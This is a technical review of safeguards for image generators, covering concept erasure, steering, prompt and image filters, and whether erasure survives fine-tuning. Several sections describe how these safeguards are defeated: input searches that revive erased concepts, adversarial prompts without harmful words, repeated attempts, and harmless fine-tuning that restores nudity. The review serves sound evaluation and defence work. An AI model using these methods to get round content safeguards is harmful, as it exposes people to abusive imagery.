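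These methods are easy to update, because a company can add a concept to the list without training anything, but anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the steering. They can be as effective as changing the weights. In Xiang's tests on I2P, 12.7% of pictures were harmful with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 13.7% with AlignGuard (listed as SafetyDPO, its earlier name). AlignGuard's own paper reported a clear lead over Safe Latent Diffusion, but part of that lead may have come from the strength setting it used for that method.

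### When safety directions conflict

Safe Latent Diffusion normally puts all its harm categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content, into one text and steers the model away from it. Xiang and colleagues measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful images with different safety texts, and found that adding categories can make a model less safe.

| Steering away from | Harmful on sexual prompts | Harmful on violent prompts |
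|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, steering the model away from sexual content almost eliminated harmful pictures, but steering it away from every harmful category at once left nearly half of the pictures harmful. Steering it away from hate alone produced more harmful pictures than no steering.

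Each category of harm gives the sampler a direction to move in, and these directions can partly cancel out. Suppose the direction away from one harm is (1, 0) and the direction away from another is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which moves the sampler only a fifth as far from the first harm as (1, 0) would. Measured inside the model, some directions were nearly opposite, and the angles between them changed from step to step.

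The problem was much milder on violent prompts, where using all the categories still reduced harmful pictures from 52.8% to 13.6%. There may be another case in a table from Zheng and colleagues, where Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of unsafe pictures on I2P's hate prompts from 21% to 41%. But some of the table's baseline figures follow another paper's protocol, so the comparison is less reliable than Xiang's.

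Xiang's team proposes steering away from only one category of harm at a time. At every step, the method compares the direction of the prompt with the direction of each harm and picks the closest match. With Safe Latent Diffusion, this reduced the share of harmful pictures from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P and from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts written for video generators. Image quality hardly changed.

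Asking a language model to pick the category before generation worked less well. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful pictures rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. A category chosen at the start can't change as the picture develops. Still, steering away from one harm at a time may work poorly for pictures that combine two, such as sexual violence.

Kil's team divides the categories further, treating nudity and sexual acts, for example, as separate sub-concepts. Their method finds the regions of the image where each sub-concept appears and steers those regions towards a safe alternative.

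### Erasure in flow-matching models

Most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Newer open models such as FLUX use flow matching and have a transformer in place of the older denoising network, so developers have to adapt or replace the methods.

*GEM*, from June 2026, trains a LoRA with a frozen copy of the model as its teacher. GEM measures how far the new model's predicted direction for an unsafe prompt is from the teacher's prediction for a safe prompt ($d_{\text{safe}}$) and from the teacher's prediction for the unsafe one ($d_{\text{unsafe}}$):

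$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d_{\text{safe}} - \eta\, d_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero once the prediction is closer to the safe direction than to the unsafe one. GEM applies the loss only to the early steps, which influence the picture's content most.

Grebe's team compared GEM with older methods and with EraseFlow, a 2025 method that trains a model to follow a safe prompt's denoising steps even when given an unsafe prompt. To measure damage to related concepts, they erased Merkel and checked whether Gemini 2.5 Flash still recognised Hillary Clinton, Nelson Mandela and Barack Obama in pictures meant to show them. They also erased the cartoon character Son Goku and ran the same check on Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy.

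| Method on FLUX | Nudity, plain prompts | Nudity, I2P prompts | Other politicians still recognised | Other characters still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 77% | 20.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 56% | 17.6% | 68% | 71% |
| UCE | 73% | 18.7% | 73% | 95% |
| EraseFlow | 42% | 9.8% | 17% | 68% |
| GEM | 10% | 6.8% | 75% | 77% |

All four methods removed Merkel and Goku almost completely. They differed mainly in what else they damaged. After EraseFlow removed Merkel, only one in six pictures of the other politicians was still recognisable. GEM did better, but after it removed Goku, Naruto was recognisable in 34% of his pictures. UCE worked best for cartoon characters but was almost useless against nudity. No method reliably prevented gory pictures. GEM eliminated them for plain prompts, but on a harder set of prompts, 51% of its pictures were still disturbing, down from 84%.

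The same paper also found that EraseFlow works about as well when its complicated training objective is simplified to ordinary matching with a teacher model. On the I2P benchmark, 9.8% of images were unsafe with the original objective and 8.5% with the simplified one.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains FLUX.1 Schnell to erase a concept, using Flow-GRPO with two rewards. One is for pictures without the concept, and the other is for good pictures from unrelated prompts. The training code spends more time on the second reward when erasure is going well. In the paper's object test, the erased objects appeared in 0.77% of pictures, and 98.1% of pictures of other objects were still correct. The paper compares this with *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which corrects the direction during sampling and needs no training. With that method, the erased objects appeared in 3.8% of pictures, but only 19.4%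 of pictures of other objects were correct.

The model's CLIP score also rose after training, which the paper presents as an improvement in the model's general ability. But the training rewards a high CLIP score, so the increase isn't independent evidence that people would find the pictures better.

Many erasure methods train on half-denoised arrays that the edited model wouldn't produce in use. Zheng's method, OPSD-Erase, instead lets the edited model generate a picture, then corrects each step to match what a frozen copy would do with a safe prompt. On Z-Image, a flow-matching model, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures on I2P's sexual prompts from 10.6% to 1.1%. The score on GenEval, the test of prompts with several objects, fell only from 61.2 to 59.1.

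Erasing seven categories of harm was harder. OPSD-Erase reduced unsafe pictures from 12.2% to 4.1%, but its GenEval score fell to 55.2. The team's adaptation of ESD reached 1.3%, but its GenEval score fell to 14.5 because it mostly failed to draw what people asked for. Kil's team found that common safety classifiers often count meaningless noise as safe, so looking only at the unsafe rate can miss this failure.

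OPSD-Erase also removed ten everyday objects at once, including bananas and umbrellas. None of them appeared in its tests, and its GenEval score stayed at 60.1. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses a similar training method to combine several single-concept erasures into one LoRA for FLUX.

The method in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) edits FLUX in only a few seconds. The paper reports that UCE leaves traces of more complex concepts, such as churches and petrol pumps. It excludes ESD from the comparison because ESD predicts noise and flow-matching models predict directions, but this difference can be overcome, since Grebe's team applied ESD's formula to directions and ran it on FLUX.

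### Does erasure delete knowledge or block the way to it?

A model that no longer draws churches when asked may have lost the ability to draw them, or only the connection between the word and the picture. The two look the same when tested with ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues call the first destruction and the second avoidance, and they argue that methods differ in which one they cause.

The paper's strongest evidence for avoidance comes from searching for inputs that might bring the concept back. After UCE, ordinary prompts produced the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures, but the most effective search raised the rate to 71.2%. For the version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers, the rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9%. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who co-wrote the paper, had helped invent both methods, so they had little reason to make them look bad.

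The same search recovered the concept in only 0.6% of pictures after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept, and in only 6.3% after STEREO. A powerful search might supply some of the missing information itself instead of finding it in the model, but if it could create the concept by itself, it should have recovered it more often after gradient ascent.

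These results suggest that some methods destroy knowledge, but gradient ascent and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and a model that has become worse at drawing in general would resist such a search too. The paper's other evidence for destruction is that gradient ascent tended to replace the erased concept with one consistent alternative, while ESD produced a wide variety of pictures. Lu's team interprets that variety as a sign that ESD cuts the model's guidance but leaves its knowledge in place. They acknowledge that the test can mislead, because avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

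Some methods passed one test but failed another. With RECE, the erased concept appeared in 7.2% of pictures under one kind of search but in 58.2% under another. When the edited models started from a picture that the original model had partly finished, STEREO completed the erased concept in up to 21% of cases and RECE in up to 45%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the original model had already made part of the picture.

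Xiong's team reports a similar result for methods that change only the prompt. Even after they remove a concept from the prompt's encoding, the denoising network sometimes adds it back because it so often appeared with the rest of the scene in the training data. To handle these cases, the team's method can check the finished image and try again with a stronger correction.

Han's team doubts that a concept can be deleted without damaging others. They argue that a diffusion model spreads each concept over many steps and layers, where it overlaps with related concepts, so erasing Van Gogh's style also damages impressionism. The damage to other politicians and cartoon characters on FLUX is consistent with this view. However, the amount of damage varied widely between methods that removed the target equally well, which means that much of it must come from the method rather than from unavoidable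 overlap.

Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation for incomplete erasure. They found that older methods leave an edited model far from the intended safe behaviour on the arrays it actually produces. A concept may therefore return because the training was incomplete, and better training could fix that. Their own method greatly reduces this gap, but it redirects the model towards a substitute, and they tested it only with text prompts. The results show that it blocks those prompts well, but not how much of the concept the model retains.

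Lu's experiments also covered only objects and artists' styles, so it's unclear how far the distinction applies to nudity or violence. They didn't include a model that had never seen the erased concepts, which would have shown how a model without that knowledge performs on each test. The same comparison is needed when a concept returns after further training, because its return proves the model had kept some knowledge only if the model relearns the concept faster than one that never had it.

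## How well do prompt and image filters hold up?

Prompt and image filters leave the generator unchanged. They can work even if the model is still able to generate the forbidden concept, so it matters less whether erasure removes that concept. But a filter has to detect harmful content without blocking too many innocent requests.

### Checking the request

The simplest prompt filter checks each request against a list of forbidden words and refuses it if any appear. This is fast and needs little computing power, and the reason for each refusal is obvious. But it misses harmful requests that use other words, and it can flag harmless ones, such as a request for a poster about breast cancer screening.

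Other filters classify the prompt's embedding, the numbers that a text encoder produces from it, so they respond to meaning as well as spelling. Latent Guard, a method from 2024, adds a small trained network $h$ to the generator's own text encoder. The network places the prompt $p$ and each forbidden concept $c_k$ in a shared space, and the filter refuses the prompt if any concept is too close:

$$\max_k\; \cos\big(h(p),\,h(c_k)\big) > \tau$$

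The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the closest concept scores 0.6, a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5 blocks the prompt and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers can add a concept to the list without retraining the network.

A language model can also judge the request against a written policy. It can take context into account, for example by allowing a picture of a wound in a first-aid manual, and the developer can change the policy by editing text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two open-weight models that work this way. The report also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that this reasoning can be slow and take a lot of computing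 power.

Some systems rewrite a risky request instead of refusing it. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Google's Nano Banana Pro does this to get safer images, while another generator, Seedream 4.5, either blocks a request or lets it through. On the T2ISafety test prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

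### Checking the picture

An image classifier scores the finished picture for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that scores both text and images. The model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, so a developer can set different thresholds for nudity and violence.

Unlike a prompt filter, an image filter checks the picture itself, so clever wording can't hide what is in it. But each image filter recognises only the harms it was built for. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker looks for sexual content, and NudeNet, a popular open-source tool, looks for exposed body parts, so neither is meant to catch gore.

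Companies use additional checks for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This can't recognise a newly generated image, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn on uploaded content. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes the same combination, plus classifiers that look for attempts to create such material.

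Outsiders can't easily judge how good these classifiers are. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some detectors learn from real abuse images, while others rely on indirect signals and can miss abuse when, for example, the child's face isn't visible. A company choosing a detector usually can't find out which kind it is buying or how often the detector misses AI-generated material.

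### Guardrails inside the generator

Ordinary filters don't use anything the generator computes between the prompt and the picture. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, Alibaba, September 2026) uses this information in three stages.

First, a small classifier reads the embedding that the generator's text encoder has already produced. It grades the prompt's sexual and gory content from 0 to 5 and checks for five protected cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts, passes harmless ones unchanged and sends the rest to the second stage.

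The second stage, called SAGE, edits the embedding. It replaces each word in turn and re-encodes the prompt to estimate how much that word contributes to the harmful meaning. Like SAFREE, it then removes the harmful direction from the suspicious words. SAFREE either edits a word fully or leaves it alone, but SAGE blends the original embedding $p_i$ with the cleaned one $\hat p_i$:

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat p_i$$

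A word exactly at the threshold gets $\gamma_i = 0.5$, and a clearly harmful one gets a value near 1. Two words whose scores fall just either side of the threshold therefore get similar values.

The third stage checks the picture about halfway through generation. In a flow-matching model, the current array $z_t$ and the predicted direction $v_\theta$ already give an estimate of the finished image:

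$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t)$$

A classifier examines this estimate and stops generation if it detects forbidden content. It was almost as accurate as a classifier that examines the finished picture, and it saved at least half of the denoising steps for each picture it stopped.

Wang's team tested the system on five recent open-weight generators, using 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model had derived mostly from real images. For comparison, they ran a separate text classifier and image classifier on the same generators.

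| | No filter | Separate filters | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with no unsafe picture | 44% to 57% | 97.0% to 98.8% | 97.9% to 98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or altered | – | 9.3% to 10.6% | 2.6% to 4.5% |

About half of the prompts produced unsafe pictures without a filter, so a safety rate of 98% means roughly 4% of the unsafe pictures still got through. InGuard's clearer advantage is that it interferes with fewer harmless requests. The rewriting stage isn't enough by itself. SAGE made only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE.

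The comparison probably favours InGuard. Its thresholds were set for each generator, while the text classifier in the separate system used the same thresholds for all of them. The classifiers were also trained on data from the same process that produced the test prompts, although the training and test data shared no source images. More importantly, *InGuard* leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work, so the 98% doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

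### How companies combine their filters

Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI combines several layers of protection, and it has done so since it released image generation in GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI said at the time that the chat model could refuse to start the generator, text and image classifiers could block the request, and a further check could block the finished picture.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes safety classifiers that check the request before generation. In Images 2.5, a language model does this first check. OpenAI also says the system assesses uploaded photographs together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. Fontana and colleagues recommended a similar approach after studying edits of people's photographs on X.

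Across all categories, 1.09% of OpenAI's adversarial test prompts led to a violating image that would have reached the user, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference isn't statistically significant. The rate was highest for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86%.

The 0.52% figure for sexual content is less precise than it looks. The percentages in that category all fit a test of 193 prompts, which would make 0.52% a single image. With one failure in 193, the true rate could plausibly be almost 3%. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to this fixed set of prompts.

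OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

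The filter raises 293 alarms, and 198 of them, or 68%, are false. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many false alarms. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 95% of the alarms would be false with the same error rates.

That may be acceptable if an alarm only means someone has to rephrase a request. It would be much worse if every alarm led to a suspended account or a report to the police, since most of the people affected would be innocent.

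A second filter can catch some of the five harmful requests that passed. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. But together the two filters flag almost 4% of harmless requests, up from 2% with one. In practice, filters tend to miss the same requests, so the gain is usually smaller than this.

### What repeated attempts do

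A user whose request is blocked can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$, the same formula used in the test of data filtering. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests may therefore fail to stop most people who are willing to make 20 attempts, because each has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the filter blocks 99%, that chance is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100.

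Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a request that the filter easily recognises may never work, in which case the formula overstates the risk. Someone who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. If a service suspends an account after three blocked requests, the chance of success at 5% per attempt falls from 64% to 14%, until the person opens another account. But the rule can also suspend ordinary users. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, someone who makes 200 harmless requests has about a 76% chance of being flagged at least three times, if the errors are independent. A service could avoid many of these mistaken suspensions by having a person review flagged requests before it suspends anyone.

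### What the attacker knows and can do

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a safeguard and yield the forbidden kind of image. The rate means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and can do. Four differences matter most:

- Knowledge of the system. Some attackers have the generator's weights and perhaps the filter's too, so they can calculate which inputs will work. Others see only the pictures and refusals that a service returns, and may prepare an attack on a model they can download in the hope that it transfers.
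- Number of tries. A test that sends each prompt once measures something different from a search that makes thousands of attempts.
- Text alone, or text with images, such as a photograph of the person to be undressed.
- One turn or many. An attacker may spread a forbidden request over a whole conversation.

Adversarial prompts written for an old model may work poorly on a new one. *InGuard* reports results for two public sets of prompts that researchers had optimised against older versions of Stable Diffusion. On the five newer generators, with no filters, one set produced pornographic images 45% to 60% of the time and the other only 1% to 26%. Blocking the second set is therefore weak evidence that a service's filters are robust.

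Most of the tests described here are near the easy end of these scales. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed set of prompts, not from a search that adapts to refusals. The published comparisons of filters mostly use single-turn, text-only prompts, which leaves out the photo editing behind the Grok scandal.

### Testing filters on 6,432 prompts

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared filters, erasure methods and image detectors on the same set of prompts. The team kept 6,432 of its initial 12,251 prompts, in 14 subcategories that range from explicit pornography to company logos and political figures. Chenyu Zhang, who led this work, also led the 2024 survey of attacks.

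Each prompt had to produce the intended risky content in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and people checked the pictures. This makes the test more demanding than older sets, in which many prompts produce nothing harmful, but it also raises the scores of the two models used to select the prompts. The paper concludes that more capable generators are riskier, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate, at 92.3%. The conclusion may well be right, because HiDream, a strong model not used in the selection, reached 90.3%, compared with 79.0% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

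For the filter test, the team generated two pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a failure if any risky picture got through. The table shows the failure rates for four of the 14 subcategories and the average for all 14.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Logos | Political figures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
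| Word list | 2.1% | 22.1% | 2.3% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 1.3% | 27.6% | 62.7% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| Sexual-image classifier | 17.2% | 83.7% | 73.7% | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Q16 image classifier | 83.4% | 25.0% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 51.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 18.2% | 2.3% | 17.7% | 8.9% |

The paper gives the text classifier's average as 17.0%, but its 14 subcategory figures average 24.7%.

The word list did best of the single filters, but Zhang and colleagues built it from the test prompts. For most categories, they used the 20 most frequent risky words in those prompts. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they added every name that appeared. A list written in advance would miss more. The test also contained only risky prompts, so it didn't measure how many harmless requests the list would block.

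Combining the four filters helped less than one might expect. On terrifying content, 18.2% of prompts got past all four, because the same prompts tended to get past several filters. If the filters' mistakes had been unrelated, the figure should have been only about 2%.

### Detectors and erasure on the same prompts

The team also tested image detectors directly on risky pictures. The sexual-image classifier caught 97.8% of the explicit pornography but only 2.2% of the bloody pictures, while Q16 caught 10.5% of the pornography and 88.5% of the bloody pictures. Averaged over all subcategories, the sexual-image classifier caught 17.1% and Q16 caught 47.9%.

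Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, caught 71.0% when given a general definition of each category and 91.8% when its instructions described the risky elements expected in each picture. The second figure is useful for scoring experiments, but it doesn't show how a live filter would perform, because people wrote those descriptions after looking at pictures made from the same prompts. A company has no such notes for a new request. Larger models weren't always better. The seven-billion-parameter version caught only 76.5% with the same descriptions.

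Nine defences that act on the generator or its sampling, including the erasure methods described earlier, had more mixed results. On violent prompts, the failure rate fell from 74.2% to 37.5% with UCE, 36.4% with a newer method called SPEED and 20.0% with RECE.

Copyrighted content was harder to block. The unmodified model failed on 82.6% of these prompts. UCE reduced the failure rate to 54.5%, but SPEED raised it slightly, to 85.4%, and training with RECE or AlignGuard ruined the model. MACE reached 28.1% but lowered the CLIP score from 31.0 to 23.9. TRCE, which fine-tunes the model, did best, with a failure rate of 15.7% and a CLIP score of 30.4. SPEED did much better on political figures, reducing failures from 91.4% to 20.1% without lowering the CLIP score. A developer who needs to block several kinds of content therefore can't choose a method based on its results for only one kind.

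### What happens when the harmful words disappear

The 2024 survey found that defences did worse when adversarial prompts contained no harmful words. Newer results support this for word lists but are less clear-cut for other filters.

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of automated attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the filters in place. An attack that avoided recognisable harmful words got past the word list in many categories, even though the list had worked well on ordinary prompts. The same attack did worst against the text classifier, because the embedding still contained the harmful meaning. Attacks that used a language model to express the harmful idea indirectly worked better against that classifier.

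A classifier that goes by meaning can catch some prompts that a word list misses, so removing the harmful words doesn't defeat every filter. But at least one type of attack worked against each type of prompt filter. The attacks succeeded even more often against image filters, although these should be less sensitive to wording. This is probably due more to the filters than to the attacks, since neither image classifier covers all 14 subcategories. Combining the filters made the attacks less successful but didn't stop them.

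Stable Diffusion 1.4 with public filters is easier to attack than a commercial service. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a human-verified attack success rate of up to 13% in tests that included OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. By 14 October, neither company had explained what it would do about the reported weaknesses, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

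### How strict should a filter be?

A stricter filter reduces the number of harmful pictures but also blocks or spoils more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. In tests by Wang's team, two ordinary text classifiers wrongly flagged 8.0% and 13.1% of harmless prompts, while InGuard's classifier flagged 3.8% to 6.6%. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, Q16 rejected so many pictures that few customers would accept it.

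At the rates Wang's team measured on one generator, Z-Image-Turbo, the separate filters would block or alter about 980 of 9,900 harmless requests, while InGuard would block or alter about 260. Both systems would miss nearly the same share of unsafe pictures. Real services would probably see fewer errors, because the test deliberately included harmless prompts that resemble risky ones. Still, the difference shows that a better filter can reduce over-refusal without letting more harmful content through.

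The right threshold for a filter depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The filter in the earlier example blocks about two harmless requests for every harmful one. That is clearly worthwhile if the harmful request is to undress a classmate, since a wrongly refused user loses a picture and the classmate could suffer for years. It's less clear for a gory battle scene, where a false alarm may stop an artist or a history teacher and a miss may only upset someone who asked for the picture.

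This is a good reason to set thresholds separately for each category, and to be strictest with sexual edits of photographs of real people. Rewriting a request can make a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets a picture. But SAGE's results show that a rewritten request can still produce an unsafe picture, so the output needs checking too.

Judging whether a company has set its filter thresholds well requires knowing both how often the filters miss violating images and how often they block acceptable requests. OpenAI reports how many violating images would have reached users of Images 2.5 but not how often acceptable requests were blocked.

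## Do safeguards survive when anyone can change the model?

A company can adjust its filters only while it runs the generator itself. People who download a model's weights can run it without the filters. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights through data filtering, erasure or safety training, and users can change the weights too.

Most people who change a model have ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new images, can teach it to draw someone's dog or imitate a studio's house style. Built-in safeguards therefore have to survive fine-tuning by people who mean no harm, as well as attempts by others to restore the forbidden content. Surviving the first should be easier.

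### Harmless training can bring erased concepts back

Two papers from late 2024 measured how often suppressed concepts return after further training on harmless images.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on three sets of cartoon pictures, which they had checked for exposed bodies. After erasure with ESD, 11.5% of test pictures showed exposed body parts. Fine-tuning on the cartoons raised the rate to an average of 27.4% across the three sets, and to 40% with the set closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. With SDD, a more aggressive erasure method, the rate rose from 4.3% to 24.8%. The same training slightly reduced the rate in an unprotected model, from 56.5% to 50.8%, so the cartoons themselves hadn't taught the model nudity.

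In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods. They fine-tuned each edited model on random examples of the same general kind as the erased concept, but never on the concept itself. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared with four of the methods, before and after this fine-tuning.

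| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

UCE hardly changed after fine-tuning, but its erasure of unsafe content was already weak, with 65% of the pictures still unsafe. Some fine-tuned models also produced erased objects that the prompt hadn't asked for, such as a car when it asked for an aeroplane.

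The new training images in these experiments didn't include the erased concept, so erasure must have left most of the knowledge the model needed to draw it.

### The SPQR benchmark

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem called *SPQR*, which stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. Robustness here means that safety withstands harmless fine-tuning. They tested 11 safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few of them on newer models, including FLUX. The fine-tuning data were everyday photographs with English captions, similar data with captions in four other languages, and artistic or medical images. Fine-tuning changed a LoRA, the cross-attention layers or the whole denoising network.

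Two classifiers judged whether pictures were safe. On a sample of 250 pictures, they missed 11% of those that at least two of three human annotators had called unsafe, and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four parts:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

A single bad result lowers the SPQR score sharply. A method called Forget-Me-Not, for example, scored 0.88 for safety, 0.94 for prompt adherence, 0.77 for quality and 0.15 for robustness. The ordinary average of these is 0.69, but the method's SPQR score is 0.39.

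| Method | Robustness, English captions | Robustness, other languages | SPQR, English captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| UCE | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ESD | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| MACE | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| STEREO | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

RECE's overall score is 0.608 in the paper's text but 0.96 in the table, and the score's four parts produce the table's figure. UCE also beat ESD on the newer models, including FLUX.

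STEREO's low score is surprising because, in Lu's experiments, it was among the hardest methods to defeat by searching for inputs that revive a concept, while UCE was easy to defeat. Under harmless fine-tuning, UCE holds up better than STEREO. A developer who has tested a model only against adversarial prompts therefore knows little about how it will behave after someone fine-tunes it on ordinary photographs.

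The robustness numbers themselves need care. The paper defines them as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in the percentage of harmful pictures after fine-tuning. If nothing changes, $R$ is 0.5, not 1. Taken literally, Forget-Me-Not's 0.15 means a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, and RECE's 0.98 means that harmful pictures became rarer. Some of the scores can't come from this formula at all. A method called SalUn began with 0.2% harmful pictures, which limits its $R$ to 0.55 even if every one of them disappeared, but the paper lists 0.73.

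The ranking may still be right, and it barely changed when Alam's team varied how they combined the parts. But the scores don't show how much safety any method lost. The before-and-after percentages in the two 2024 papers are better evidence of that.

In SPQR, all 11 models produced more realistic pictures after fine-tuning on the English captions, and all matched their prompts at least as well as before. A developer who checked only those qualities would conclude that the update had gone well, without knowing whether the safeguards had survived.

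### Why suppressed concepts return

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suspect the problem is that erasure optimises for safety only at one particular set of weights, not at those nearby. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, which may be enough to reach a set that is still unsafe.

Kim's team argues more specifically that fine-tuning begins by undoing the safety update. In their experiments, nudity returned before the model had learned the cartoon style. They also isolated the change that fine-tuning had made and applied its reverse to the original model, which then produced less nudity. So the cartoon training had apparently changed the model in a way close to the opposite of the safety training.

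Suriyakumar and colleagues proved why erased concepts return in a simplified, linear diffusion model. Suppose erasure moved the weights one unit in some direction, and later training moves them three units, with 0.2 of each unit in the opposite direction to the erasure. The later training then undoes 60% of the erasure, whatever its purpose. In their model, some of the concept inevitably returns whenever later training moves the weights even slightly back. Real networks are not linear, so we can't use the proof to predict how large the effect will be in Stable Diffusion.

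These accounts are compatible, and none of the experiments was designed to distinguish between them. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers a fourth, which concerns attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Some heads change very little during fine-tuning. After an erased model was fine-tuned, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. The paper concludes that erasure shouldn't rely on the stable heads.

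### Safeguards meant to last

Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed an early defence in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. Their method separates harmful and harmless images in the model's internal representation to make the harmful ones harder to recover. Boheng Li and colleagues found that it noticeably degraded harmless images and was only slightly more durable than ordinary erasure.

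Their own method, ResAlign, rehearses the fine-tuning during erasure. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \beta\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The first term suppresses harmful content in the current model, the second protects ordinary pictures, and the third penalises any harmful ability that the simulated training restores. ResAlign treats $\theta'$ as the weights that best fit the new data while staying close to $\theta$, because tracing how $\theta$ affects $\theta'$ through every training step would take too much memory. It also varies the simulated data and training methods so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one kind of fine-tuning.

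Jun Li and colleagues propose SHACE, which freezes the 30 most stable heads so that erasure changes other parts of the model. They erased guns from a model, then personalised it with four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns appeared in the paper's basic test and in a search for adversarial prompts.

| Method | Basic test, before → after | Adversarial search, before → after |
|---|---|---|
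| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

With a LoRA instead, ResAlign didn't weaken at all on these two tests. SHACE weakened slightly but still let fewer guns through.

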